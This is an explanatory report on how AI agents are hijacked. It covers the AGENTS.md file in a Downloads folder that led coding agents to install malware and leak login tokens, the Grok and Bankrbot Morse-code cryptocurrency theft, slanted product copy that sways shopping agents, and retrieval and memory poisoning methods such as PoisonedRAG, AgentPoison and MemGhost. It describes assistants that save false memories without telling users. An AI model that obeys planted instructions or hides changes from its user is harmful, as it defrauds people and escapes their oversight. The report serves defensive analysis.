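Many malicious skills also don't need to deceive a model. Of the 157 malicious skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions. Only 24 tried to override them, although milder attempts to influence the agent were common. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 skills that hid a payload behind a harmless description into groups, the largest of which is malicious installers, with 34. A user who runs the setup step gives the attacker control whatever the model does afterwards,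 so these cases are closer to traditional malware than to the stranger's email.

Ox Security, a company that sells software for checking such components, surveyed 542,207 skills, MCP tool servers and ordinary code packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions hidden in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged and 26% of the flagged skills. 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions for agents to send data out. These percentages cover only components that had already looked suspicious, so nobody can use them to estimate how many of all those surveyed are dangerous without knowing how many were flagged.

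Ox found no flagged skills that ran code automatically during installation, which seems to conflict with the 34 malicious installers. The definitions probably differ. Unlike a code package, which can run a script automatically when installed, a skill usually contains a written instruction to run a setup command. One survey may count that as an instruction to the agent and another as an installer.

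Ox found that 67% of the tool servers ran on the publisher's own computers, where an outsider can't see the code or tell when it changes. This makes tool servers harder to inspect than skills. Comparing versions would often not have helped, since 82% were malicious from the first version Ox saw. OX Security's *ClickFix Phishing Pages Discovered in 24 npm Packages* summarises a separate test in which nine of eleven marketplaces accepted a malicious server without reviewing it. That shows how easily an attacker could publish one, but the server belonged to the researchers.

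### An agent that obeyed

In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported that an agent on a customer's computer had started to follow an attacker's orders. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) traces the orders to a file called AGENTS.md. Developers put a file of this name in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project. This one was in the customer's Downloads folder, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines, and contained an instruction to install a malicious package named function-color. Forever's software blocked the installation. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that the software stopped the agent in the middle of a session, as it was trying to install the package.

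This is stronger evidence than a payload on a web page, because an agent read the file and acted on it outside any test, though the hijacking was only partial. The evidence comes from one company, which sells the software that stopped the attack and doesn't name the customer. Nobody knows how the file reached the folder. Forever showed that a website can save such a file there without a click, and according to Clubic the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed this with a harmless file, but that doesn't show that a website did so in this case.

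Forever then reran the attack in isolation. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, mostly with a harmless program in place of the real package. It also changed settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too. The attack is limited because Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted only after the user has worked there. Working there seems to be common enough. Clubic reports that half of Forever's customers had at least sometimes started an agent in Downloads, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times.

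Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write their own file. It presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway, and the change redirected the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server. This worked about half the time. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* attributes both the malicious package and the token theft to the file on the customer's machine, but the token theft was the researchers' experiment.

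TechRadar also reports Forever's view that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since the agents work as designed. Training a model to distinguish instructions from data wouldn't help much here, because an AGENTS.md file is supposed to contain instructions. The agent correctly treated the file as instructions but could not detect that the wrong person had written it. Asking the user before installing anything would help, as would refusing to trust instruction files in folders that websites can write to.

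A less reliable account, fixvibecode's blog post *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It*, relays a case from the security company Field Effect in which nothing stopped the attack. A developer copied a project from the internet, and its configuration led a coding agent to download and run a password-stealing program in under two minutes. If the account is accurate, this was a full hijacking with a real victim, but it is second-hand and does not name the victim.

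### Two cryptocurrency thefts

The clearest publicly reported loss involves two bots on the social network X. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public posts. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency trades that people request in plain language. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with the bot, so Grok's account had one. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* describes how someone took much of the wallet's contents on May 4, 2026. The attacker first sent the wallet a membership token that allowed it to make larger transfers, then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot. Grok posted the translation, which was an order to transfer 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, and Bankrbot made the transfer.

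Attack of the Fanboy places the attack between direct and indirect injection. The attacker prompted Grok directly, and Grok only translated a message and posted it. Bankrbot then received what looked like a valid order from the account that owned the wallet. It had no basis for rejecting the order unless someone had told it that strangers can choose what Grok posts.

The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) records that Bankr's developers had already cut Grok off in March 2025, after it created 17 cryptocurrencies through their service. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, Bankr had a rule against acting on Grok's replies but didn't carry it over to the latest version of the bot. Bankr restored the rule after the theft.

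The Insider puts the theft at about $200,000, and *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* puts it at roughly $175,000. A Bankr developer said 80% had been returned, leaving about $35,000 to $40,000, some or all of which the attacker might keep as an informal reward for finding the weakness. The victim is also hard to identify because the wallet belonged to a chatbot's account.

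The cause of a second theft, on May 19, is much less certain. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, including one belonging to the entrepreneur Austen Allred, and that Bankr promised to repay all losses. Estimates of the amount stolen start at about $150,000, and The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* gives at least $170,000. Three wallets linked to the attacker held $440,000, but some of that may have come from elsewhere.

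Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, attributed this theft to the same trust between Grok and Bankrbot. In his post, which The Merkle reproduces, he cites a reply from @bankrbot and writes only that this seems to be the cause. @bankrbot publishes both company announcements and the bot's automated replies, so the explanation may have come from the bot itself. Other details suggest that the attacker had stolen the private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet. Allred saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check for malware. Those steps make sense if someone stole the keys but would be unnecessary if someone had only tricked the bot. The Merkle also describes Morse code as part of this attack, although the other reports connect it with the theft of May 4.

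### Why so few losses are public

Neither theft combines a named victim, a measured loss and a well-established cause. The record may be this thin because serious attacks are still rare. The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues found only ten pages with instructions to steal data, and one attacker made over half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Criminals may also have little to gain so far. Zscaler had to give its test agent a payment tool and unlimited spending before instructions on a page could make it send money, and few people would set up an agent that way.

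Attacks may also be failing. Most of the models in Zscaler's test didn't pay, and Google judged most of the malicious instructions it found on the web unsophisticated. Failure is a reasonable explanation for attacks through web pages but a poor one for attacks on coding agents, because Codex obeyed the file from the customer's computer more than 90% of the time. An attacker who gets a file like that to a coding agent should usually succeed unless the user's settings or other software block the attack.

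Some victims also probably never find out. EchoLeak would have looked like a broken image, and few firms would investigate a $3 charge for a software licence. Function-color went unnoticed for about two years before anyone documented the campaign behind it. If a malicious skill steals a password and someone uses the password a month later, the victim will probably see an ordinary account theft. Both Bankr thefts involved cryptocurrency, whose transfers anyone can look up, and in the May 4 case the order was a public post. Such thefts are much easier to notice than a client list leaving by email, so cryptocurrency thefts are probably overrepresented in the public record.

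Companies that do notice a hijacking may not disclose it, and nearly all of the evidence from real computers and websites in these cases comes from security vendors, who gain from publicity about the threat. The number of incidents is therefore hard to estimate, and could be higher or lower than reports suggest. Incident databases don't solve the problem if they record attempts as losses, as the OECD entry on Zscaler's research does.

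For web pages, the small number of known losses probably reflects attacks that are rare and mostly crude. For coding agents, a small number is weaker evidence of safety, because the attacks work well in tests and their effects are easy to mistake for something else. Forever's researchers told Help Net Security that blocking a known malicious package is routine, and that they looked closer only because of where the order came from. Someone who saw only the package would have recorded an ordinary malware infection and not mentioned an agent.

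## Can an agent be misled by slanted content that contains no commands?

In semantic manipulation, the attacker tries to sway the agent's conclusion through a text's wording, sequence, apparent authority or emotional tone. The text contains no command that investigators could find afterwards, unlike the file in the Downloads folder and the post to Bankrbot.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to choose between two document scanners. The first costs £180, scans 40 pages a minute and has a two-year guarantee. The second costs £210, scans 30 pages a minute and has a one-year guarantee, but its product page describes it as the industry standard for accounting firms. If the assistant recommends the second and she buys it, she pays £30 more for a slower machine. Every sentence on both pages describes a product, so a filter could catch the problem only by checking whether accounting firms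 use the scanner and whether that should matter to her. Limiting the assistant's actions wouldn't help, since she asked it for a recommendation.

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 first chose the best of several products, citing its construction and thermal properties. When the researchers added fake popularity labels such as "Amazon's Choice" to an inferior product, the model switched to that one and cited the labels. The paper uses this case to illustrate how the failure happens, so the case isn't evidence of how often it happens.

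Franklin and colleagues also put the evasion of automated critics in this class, although a disguised instruction is still a command.

### Biases without an attacker

Framing means that the same facts lead to different judgements when presented differently. Anchoring means that an early piece of information, even an arbitrary one, pulls later judgements towards it. Franklin and colleagues cite studies that found both in language models, but many of the experiments they cite for this class show only that a bias exists, because nobody in them tried to exploit it.

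In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether a text's supposed author changes how models judge it. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. The conditions differed only in what the prompt said about the author. When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90%. When it named "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. The largest drop was 6.18%, in DeepSeek Reasoner.

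The size of the drop depended on the topic and the model. For statements about international politics, it was 24.43% for DeepSeek Reasoner but only 2.64% for OpenAI's o3-mini. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement rose slightly when the statements were attributed to a Chinese author. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", because it predicted that a Chinese author would follow Beijing's position. An attacker might exploit this by putting a false byline on a rival's report, but the tactic would work only on some topics and against some models. The study measured agreement with a statement, not what an agent would do next.

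*More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested six models on 300 arithmetic problems, which have a correct answer. Each problem describes two totals, such as what two people spent, and the model has to say whether the second is more than, less than or equal to the first. The researchers put one of these terms into the question, or into a remark such as that one person often spends more. They then measured how often each model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. The models rarely gave "equal" as a wrong answer when the wording was neutral, but wording that contained "equal" raised the rate of this error to as much as 94%.

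The errors sometimes went in the opposite direction to the wording. With neutral wording at the end of the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly answered "more" 46% of the time. Wording that contained "more" cut this to 20% or 25%, depending on its form, while a remark containing "less" raised it to 58%. When the models reasoned freely before answering, most of the error rates fell below 30%, so the problem is probably smaller for agents that reason first than the one-word results suggest.

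Emotional tone may also affect an agent's choices. Franklin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) in which shopping agents read distressing stories about trauma and then chose groceries within a budget. The stories made the baskets less nutritious, with large effects across models and budgets. Shopping is closer to an agent's real work than rating statements. But a less healthy basket doesn't benefit any particular seller, and the result as described doesn't show that a story can steer an agent towards a chosen product.

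A fact's position in a text also affects how accurately models retrieve it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a study in which retrieval accuracy differed by 15 to 25 percentage points between the first position and the middle. A seller could therefore try to hide a drawback halfway down a long page.

### Sellers who compete by wording

An attacker can use an agent's bias only if they can trigger it from outside and predict how it will affect the agent's choice. Several studies have tested this by changing what a seller says about a product.

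In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop where an agent picks one of eight products. The agent first made 200 choices with the products in random positions. A second model, acting for one seller, was then shown the listings and every product's market share and told to rewrite the seller's product description without inventing features. The agent repeated the 200 choices with the new description and the products in the same positions as before. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

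These averages cover 24 combinations of product category and model. The new description made no significant difference in 18 of them and raised the share by 9.0 to 23.6 points in the other six. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24, so most of the six are probably real. But slant may not explain all of them, because the seller's model had a list of the product's features and could have added true, useful information that the old description left out.

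Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) separated information from presentation more carefully in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and asked which it would recommend. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The increase is what the sentence is worth to the seller. If a sentence is worth 20%, a seller can charge $120 for headphones that a rival sells for $100 and still win half the recommendations.

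The experiment covered seven models and 113,472 trials. At equal prices, six of the sentences or sentence pairs each won at least 95% of the time, but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. A study that reports only win rates can therefore make a trivial influence look as strong as a large one.

In one test, one product's page said that nine out of ten buyers keep it, and the other's said that one in ten returns it. The positive wording produced one of the largest price premiums in the study. Since the two statements give the same fact, this is good evidence that wording alone can make a user pay more. But the models had to answer with a single word, and Shafiei and colleagues found larger biases in that format.

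Winning against an identical product is also easier than overcoming a preference the model already has. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) set invented skincare brands against well-known ones with the same specifications. The invented brand won about 4% of the time with a neutral description. They then gave it five kinds of marketing copy.

| Marketing copy | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Overall |
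|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (such as clinical trials) | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
| Social proof (such as testimonials) | 7% | 69% | 81% | 51% |
| Anchoring | 0% | 34% | 3% | 13% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 12% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 25% | 2% | 10% |

The authority copy had the same effect as raising the product's rating by 0.17 stars or cutting its price by 15.3%. However, it included invented evidence, such as a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. A careful shopper would also prefer a skin cream backed by a real trial, so the 73% reflects how readily models believe false evidence at least as much as how they respond to tone. Copy that relied on sales pressure is closer to pure slant, and it had little effect except on GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the three models.

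The effect of stronger claims depends on the model. When Chu and Hou made the authority claims more aggressive, the invented brand's success rate rose to 92.5% with GPT-4o mini but fell to 8.8% with Claude Sonnet. A seller who doesn't know which model a buyer uses could therefore lose sales by exaggerating. Updates can also change a model's behavior. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favored products in the bottom row before an update and products in the top row after it.

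*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested agents by altering shop pages before the agents saw them, and also found that the exact wording matters. Simple cues had the most influence when prices and ratings gave the agent no reason to prefer either product. This suggests that slant would have less effect on the bookkeeper's choice, because the scanners differ in price and speed. However, DeepSeek-R1's mistake shows that clear differences don't always protect the user.

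These are all sandbox tests, and real cases would be hard to find. The web scans by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google searched for phrases typical of commands, so they would have missed a page that only praises a product. Both scans found planted requests for promotion, so some site owners want to influence what models recommend. Marketers also have a name, generative engine optimisation, for writing content that AI systems will mention more often. But neither fact shows that an agent has chosen a worse product because of slanted wording. An investigator would have to rerun the agent without that wording to see whether its choice changed.

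### Descriptions of the model itself

Franklin and colleagues describe persona hyperstition as a feedback loop. They take the name from "hyperstition", a fiction that becomes real by circulating. In their example, people online keep calling a chatbot "RoboStalin" because of its writing style. The nickname reaches the model through a web search or its next round of training, and when someone asks the chatbot for its surname, it answers "Stalin". People then post that answer, which spreads the nickname further.

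Franklin and colleagues suggest this "arguably" happened with Grok in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, said a change in the software around the model had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Days later, xAI gave a different explanation for some answers from its newer model, Grok 4. It said that when users asked for the model's surname, Grok 4 had searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts.

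If the first explanation is right, the original posts came from faulty instructions and the conversations Grok was replying to. The "MechaHitler" meme can't have caused the posts that started it, although older descriptions of Grok as a chatbot that defies political correctness might have contributed. The surname answers fit the feedback loop much better, since Grok did repeat public text about itself as its own self-description. But a model that looks up its name and repeats a bad search result hasn't necessarily changed its personality. Users may also have asked leading questions to get a shocking answer.

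Testing these explanations would require running the same version of Grok with the same instructions and questions, with and without posts about Grok in its search results. To test the effect of training, xAI would have to train two copies of the model on data that differed only in those posts. Outsiders can't run either test on a closed model, and in its statements xAI gave a diagnosis but reported no such comparison. The other evidence that Franklin and colleagues cite is mainly theory and long conversations with Claude, which don't isolate the effect of public descriptions either. Matija Franklin's claim on X, reported by The Decoder, that such attacks "aren't theoretical" therefore fits the experiments with sellers much better than it fits persona hyperstition. The Grok case may also have involved no attacker, since people could have spread the meme as a joke.

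### When does slant become an attack?

The most serious objection to treating slanted content as a class of attack is that you can't tell from an agent's mistake whether anyone attacked it. The scanner's maker could have written the same page before anyone used AI agents, since advertisers have always called their products the industry standard. A reviewer could also sincerely overrate a slow scanner. The assistant might make the same bad recommendation after reading an ordinary advertisement, a sincere review or a page written to mislead it.

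One answer is to count only false claims as attacks. Chu and Hou consider real evidence legitimate marketing, call vague phrases such as "clinically proven" a grey area, and say invented evidence may be false advertising. This rule would cover the fake clinical trial but not the sentence about nine out of ten buyers, which can be true and still make an agent overpay. It would also treat the reviewer's honest mistake as an attack.

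Franklin and colleagues instead define a trap by its purpose, as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent. This definition covers true statements meant to mislead but not honest mistakes. However, purpose is hard to establish from a web page. In the mock shop, the seller's model wrote its description specifically to appeal to AI buyers, but it would be odd to call that an attack if the description helped them notice a good product's real advantages.

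A third approach is to ask whether the user ended up worse off. Buecheler and colleagues warn that influence alone doesn't show that a model is biased, because a sentence such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be a good reason to prefer a product. But in their test with two versions of the same fact, a user who follows the recommendation can pay more for an equivalent product. Allouah and colleagues measured changes in market share but not whether buyers got worse products, so they established influence but not harm.

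Harm is probably the best test of whether users need protection, while falsehood and purpose matter more for deciding whom to blame. The bookkeeper is £30 worse off whether the scanner's maker meant to fool an agent or a person. She could tell her assistant to judge scanners by price and speed. In the mock shop, telling agents to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it and reduced the effect of an "Overall Pick" badge, though a product's position on the page still affected their choices. She could also have the assistant check the maker's claims against other sources, but that won't help if someone has planted the same false claim in those sources.

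## Can an attacker corrupt what an agent remembers or looks up?

A false claim does more damage if it gets into a source that an agent consults repeatedly. The bookkeeper's assistant has two such sources. It searches the firm's shared folder of contracts, invoices and supplier details when a question comes up, and it writes its own notes about her preferences and past tasks.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever selects passages to give the model. It turns each passage and the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and selects the few passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Some agents search their own notes in the same way. Others, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, keep their core notes in text files and load them at the start of every session.

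### What a planted passage has to do

Suppose someone adds a page to the firm's folder, and the page lists a false account number for a supplier, Harlow Paper. The attack works only if the retriever selects that page when the bookkeeper asks where to send Harlow's payment. The model must then use the false number, even if another passage gives the right one. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. The chance of success is the chance that the retriever selects the page, multiplied by the chance that the page then changes the answer.

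One of their experiments shows why an attacker needs both. They planted five passages for each of 100 factual questions in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The retriever also selected five passages per question, so all five could be the attacker's.

| What each planted passage contained | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
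| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by a false passage | 96% | 97% |

The retriever selects a copy of the question because the two are so similar, but the copy contains nothing false for the model to repeat. Putting the question in front of the false passage makes the retriever select the combined text, which does contain a false claim. The attacker in this test could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model.

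### How far the early rates depend on the test

Zou and colleagues got similar results with collections of 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages, where the attack succeeded 99% and 91% of the time. The size of the collection matters little because a planted passage competes only with the passages most similar to the question. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so the model usually received almost nothing except the attacker's text.

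When the model read 50 retrieved passages, of which at most five were planted, the attack's success rate in the 5.2-million-passage collection fell from 99% to 41%. Even this test probably favored the attacker, since many of the other 45 passages may not have answered the question. If the firm's folder contains forty old invoices with Harlow's correct account number, they will compete with the false page to be retrieved, and contradict it if it is retrieved too. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one passage per question and reports better results than existing attacks, so attackers may not need to outnumber the correct entries.

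Hiding the retriever from the attacker gave little protection. When Zou and colleagues let the attacker examine the retriever and tune the passages to it, the attack did no better against PaLM 2, the Google model used in the main tests. The attacker also had the exact wording of each question, which may matter more. But rephrasing each question before the search reduced the success rates only to between 79% and 93%, so a good guess at the wording may be enough.

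Checking retrieved passages for relevance didn't solve the problem either. Two systems designed to make better use of relevant passages still gave the attacker's answer 73% to 87% of the time, because the planted passages were highly relevant. An agent that chose its own searches was harder to fool, but it still gave the attacker's answer 52% to 72% of the time. The attack didn't change any of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed it.

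These rates are out of date, since the models tested are from 2023 or earlier. The questions also had short factual answers, such as the name of a company's chief executive. The scoring slightly favoured the attacker, because a program counted any reply containing the false answer as a success. When people checked GPT-4's replies, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%. Newer models may be better at noticing a false passage, but the retriever selects passages before the model reads them, so a better model helps only with the generation condition.

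The attacker also has to get the passages into the collection. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker can do this, though they cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A private folder is harder to reach, unless the firm automatically files attachments from strangers or an employee helps the attacker.

### Triggers and ordinary queries

An attacker who can't predict the question can use a trigger phrase instead. *AgentPoison* (2024) uses software to find a phrase that gives any query containing it an embedding close to those of the planted entries and far from all others. The retriever then selects the planted entries when the phrase appears and is unlikely to select them otherwise. In tests on three kinds of agent, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with a very small share of poisoned entries.

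The query must contain the phrase, which limits who could use this attack. The bookkeeper has no reason to type a phrase that an attacker's software produced, so the attacker would have to get it into something she copies, such as a template. The attacker also needs an embedding model to search for the phrase, although a phrase found with one model often works on others.

Some attackers can corrupt an agent's memory without direct access to it. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker only sends ordinary queries to an agent that remembers its past work. Each query asks about something a victim is likely to mention later and adds reasoning steps that connect it to the attacker's target. The agent follows these steps and stores the result. The attacker then repeats the query with less and less of the added text, until the agent supplies the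 false reasoning itself and stores records that look like its own completed work.

If the bookkeeper's colleagues shared her assistant's memory, one of them could use this method to plant the false claim that Harlow's payments go through another company. A stranger would need permission to use the assistant, and the attack wouldn't affect the bookkeeper if each user had a separate memory.

According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, more than 95% of attempts to plant a record in an agent's memory succeeded, and the overall attack worked more than 70% of the time. The article cites a January 2026 paper that attributes these rates to idealised conditions. An almost empty memory would be one such condition, because the agent would have few genuine records to retrieve instead of the planted ones.

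### One email to a current assistant

The most detailed recent test is by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They sent emails through a real mail server to assistants with long-term memory, mixing one malicious message with ordinary ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved a false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and then behaved as the attacker wanted in a separate session. In one case, the false memory was that the user's daily transfer limit had risen to $10,000.

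The attacker could send only one email, got no feedback, and didn't know which model the assistant used. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model, MemGhost, to write these emails, using a simplified copy of an assistant. The training rewarded emails that got the false memory saved without the assistant mentioning it. An email got full credit if the memory was saved in a file that loads every session, but only a fifth as much if the assistant would have to search for the memory later, so MemGhost learned to target files that always load.

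The table gives the success rates on 56 cases held out of MemGhost's training. In one condition, the assistant works in the background, checks the inbox on a schedule and may send the user no message. In the other, the user asks it to check the inbox and reads the reply.

| Model running the assistant | Success in the background | Success when the user reads the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
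| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

A simple request to save the memory without mentioning it never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked 78.6% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast in the background.

MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory 98.2% of the time, but it did well in the second condition because it often printed its reasoning in the reply, which revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that assistants trained to work quietly may hide such attacks better.

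The choice of test cases probably raised these rates. The researchers wrote 200 candidate cases, put each false memory directly into an OpenClaw assistant running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 cases where it changed the assistant's behaviour as intended. If the attack would have failed in all 92 discarded cases, its success rate against GPT-5.4 in the background would drop from 87.5% to about 47% when measured across all 200 candidates. The researchers also wrote each later question to bring up the false memory, so the results don't show how often a user's ordinary questions would do so.

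The tests also start with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show whether it would get past spam filters or checks on the sender, as The Hacker News notes in *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026). MemGhost is a strong proof of concept on software that people use, but the attacks were on test accounts.

Asking the assistant to report its actions helps the user notice an attack. When the user asked OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, to list what it had checked and done, the rate of fully hidden attacks fell from 75% to 1.8%. But the assistant still saved the false memory 67.9% of the time, and the memory affected its later behaviour 48.2% of the time. A user who read the report would have to find the false note and delete it. Automatic defences did worse; DataSentinel, which checks incoming text for planted instructions, missed about 92% of MemGhost's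 emails.

### Does summarising remove the poison?

Many memory systems save a summary of each session instead of the full text. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, models how these systems save and load information. After session *t*, the system updates its memory by *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ), where *τ*ₜ is the record of the session and *U* covers any extracting or merging of information. Before each session, it selects what to load by *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the user's new request. The attacker can insert text into a tool's result in one session but can't change the memory system or any later results. The false information must therefore remain in memory after the update *U* and be relevant enough to a later request for *ρ* to select it.

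Summarising could remove the false information as unimportant, or it could make the problem worse by removing only the source. If the stranger's email says that Harlow Paper has changed banks, the assistant might shorten this to a note with the new account number. The note would no longer show that the information came from a stranger, so the assistant would have less reason to doubt it next month.

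MemGhost's results suggest that an assistant's own rewriting is a weak filter. In the background tests with GPT-5.4, the assistant saved a usable version of the false memory 96.4% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the text files with a searchable database called Mem0, the attack still succeeded in 85.7% of background cases with OpenClaw, so it does not depend on files that load every session. But the later questions deliberately brought up the planted memories, and a real user's stored memory would contain months of other notes.

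### Companies that plant recommendations

Companies have already tried to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt tells the assistant to summarize the page, and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, including one that sold security products.

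Unlike the stranger's email, this text arrives as the user's own message when the user clicks the button, so even an assistant that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have reason to obey it. The prompts are also easy to produce. Microsoft traced them to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET. The tools' makers advertise them as a way for websites to build a "presence in AI memory".

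Microsoft's report is good evidence of attempts but much weaker evidence of harm. Microsoft demonstrates the method with a fictional website that ends up in an assistant's list of saved memories. It also says results varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked. It gives no figures for how many users clicked, how many memories changed, or whether any assistant later gave a worse recommendation. The report opens with an invented story about a finance chief who commits millions to a poor supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice. Microsoft then writes, "This isn't a thought experiment," which is true of the attempts but not of the finance chief's loss.

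Criminals seem to have made less use of memory attacks. A threat analyst quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) says that attackers don't yet use the method widely and that most examples come from researchers. A successful attack would be hard to spot, though, because a user who gets a biased recommendation has little reason to connect it with a button they clicked months earlier.

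### Poisoned examples and feedback

Developers often put a few worked examples in an agent's context to show it how to do a task. If an attacker adds three examples in which an assistant approves Harlow's invoices without checking them, the model may approve a fourth the same way, even without an instruction to do so.

The evidence for poisoned examples overlaps with the evidence for poisoned memory, because an agent that retrieves records of its past work can use them as examples. The attack through ordinary queries exploits this by getting the agent to store false reasoning. An attacker might also tamper with the feedback an agent learns from, for example by giving high ratings to every answer that recommends a certain product. Neither PoisonedRAG nor MemGhost tests this kind of attack.

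### Why one-session tests miss delayed effects

A typical hijacking test checks only what the agent has done by the end of its task. An assistant that drafts the bookkeeper's replies and sends nothing to the attacker passes, even if it has saved a false account number. The harm comes weeks later, when she asks it to pay Harlow, and by then the malicious email may be gone. Truong-Le and colleagues note that an attack can also be inserted in one component and activated in another, so testing either one alone may miss it.

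A dangerous note can look harmless, so inspecting the memory at the end of the session would catch only some attacks. Franklin and colleagues describe stored information that becomes malicious only when the agent retrieves it in a particular context. For example, a note that Harlow's invoices already have approval looks ordinary, but it could lead the agent to accept a false invoice that arrives later.

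An attacker can also change an agent's memory gradually. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by one of the researchers, describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Attacks that waited for a trigger and attacks that slowly changed behaviour could both pass checks of individual steps, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. Because the attacks were simulated, the study doesn't measure how often real attackers use them.

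Zhang and colleagues argue that most earlier benchmarks test only half of the attack. Some test for immediate hijacking, while others start with a store that is already corrupt and don't test how an attacker could corrupt it. In a full test, the evaluator has to deliver the payload, end the session, and then ask a relevant question in a new one. Even a full test will miss a corrupted memory that has no effect until after the last session tested.

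The delay also makes the damage harder to repair. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the operating system could protect an agent's memory, instructions and settings after an attacker had hijacked the agent. The operating system could record every change, but a malicious note can look the same as a legitimate one because the same program can write both to the same file. File protections either left the attacker another way in or blocked the agent's normal updates, and detectors flagged much of the agent's ordinary activity as suspicious.

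Protected backups restored the correct files after every corruption that Chen and colleagues tested, but someone has to know which backup is clean. If the bookkeeper discovers a false account number in June and doesn't know when it arrived, she may have to restore a backup from several months earlier, and the assistant will lose every legitimate note it has made since that backup.

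## Can a hijacked agent be turned against the person supervising it?

The bookkeeper will restore a backup only if she notices a problem, and a hijacked assistant can make the problem harder to notice. A human-in-the-loop attack has three steps: the attacker hijacks the agent, the agent presents something misleading, and the person approves it or acts on it. In the earlier example, the stranger's email hijacks the assistant, the assistant describes the transfer of the client list as a routine backup, and the bookkeeper approves it.

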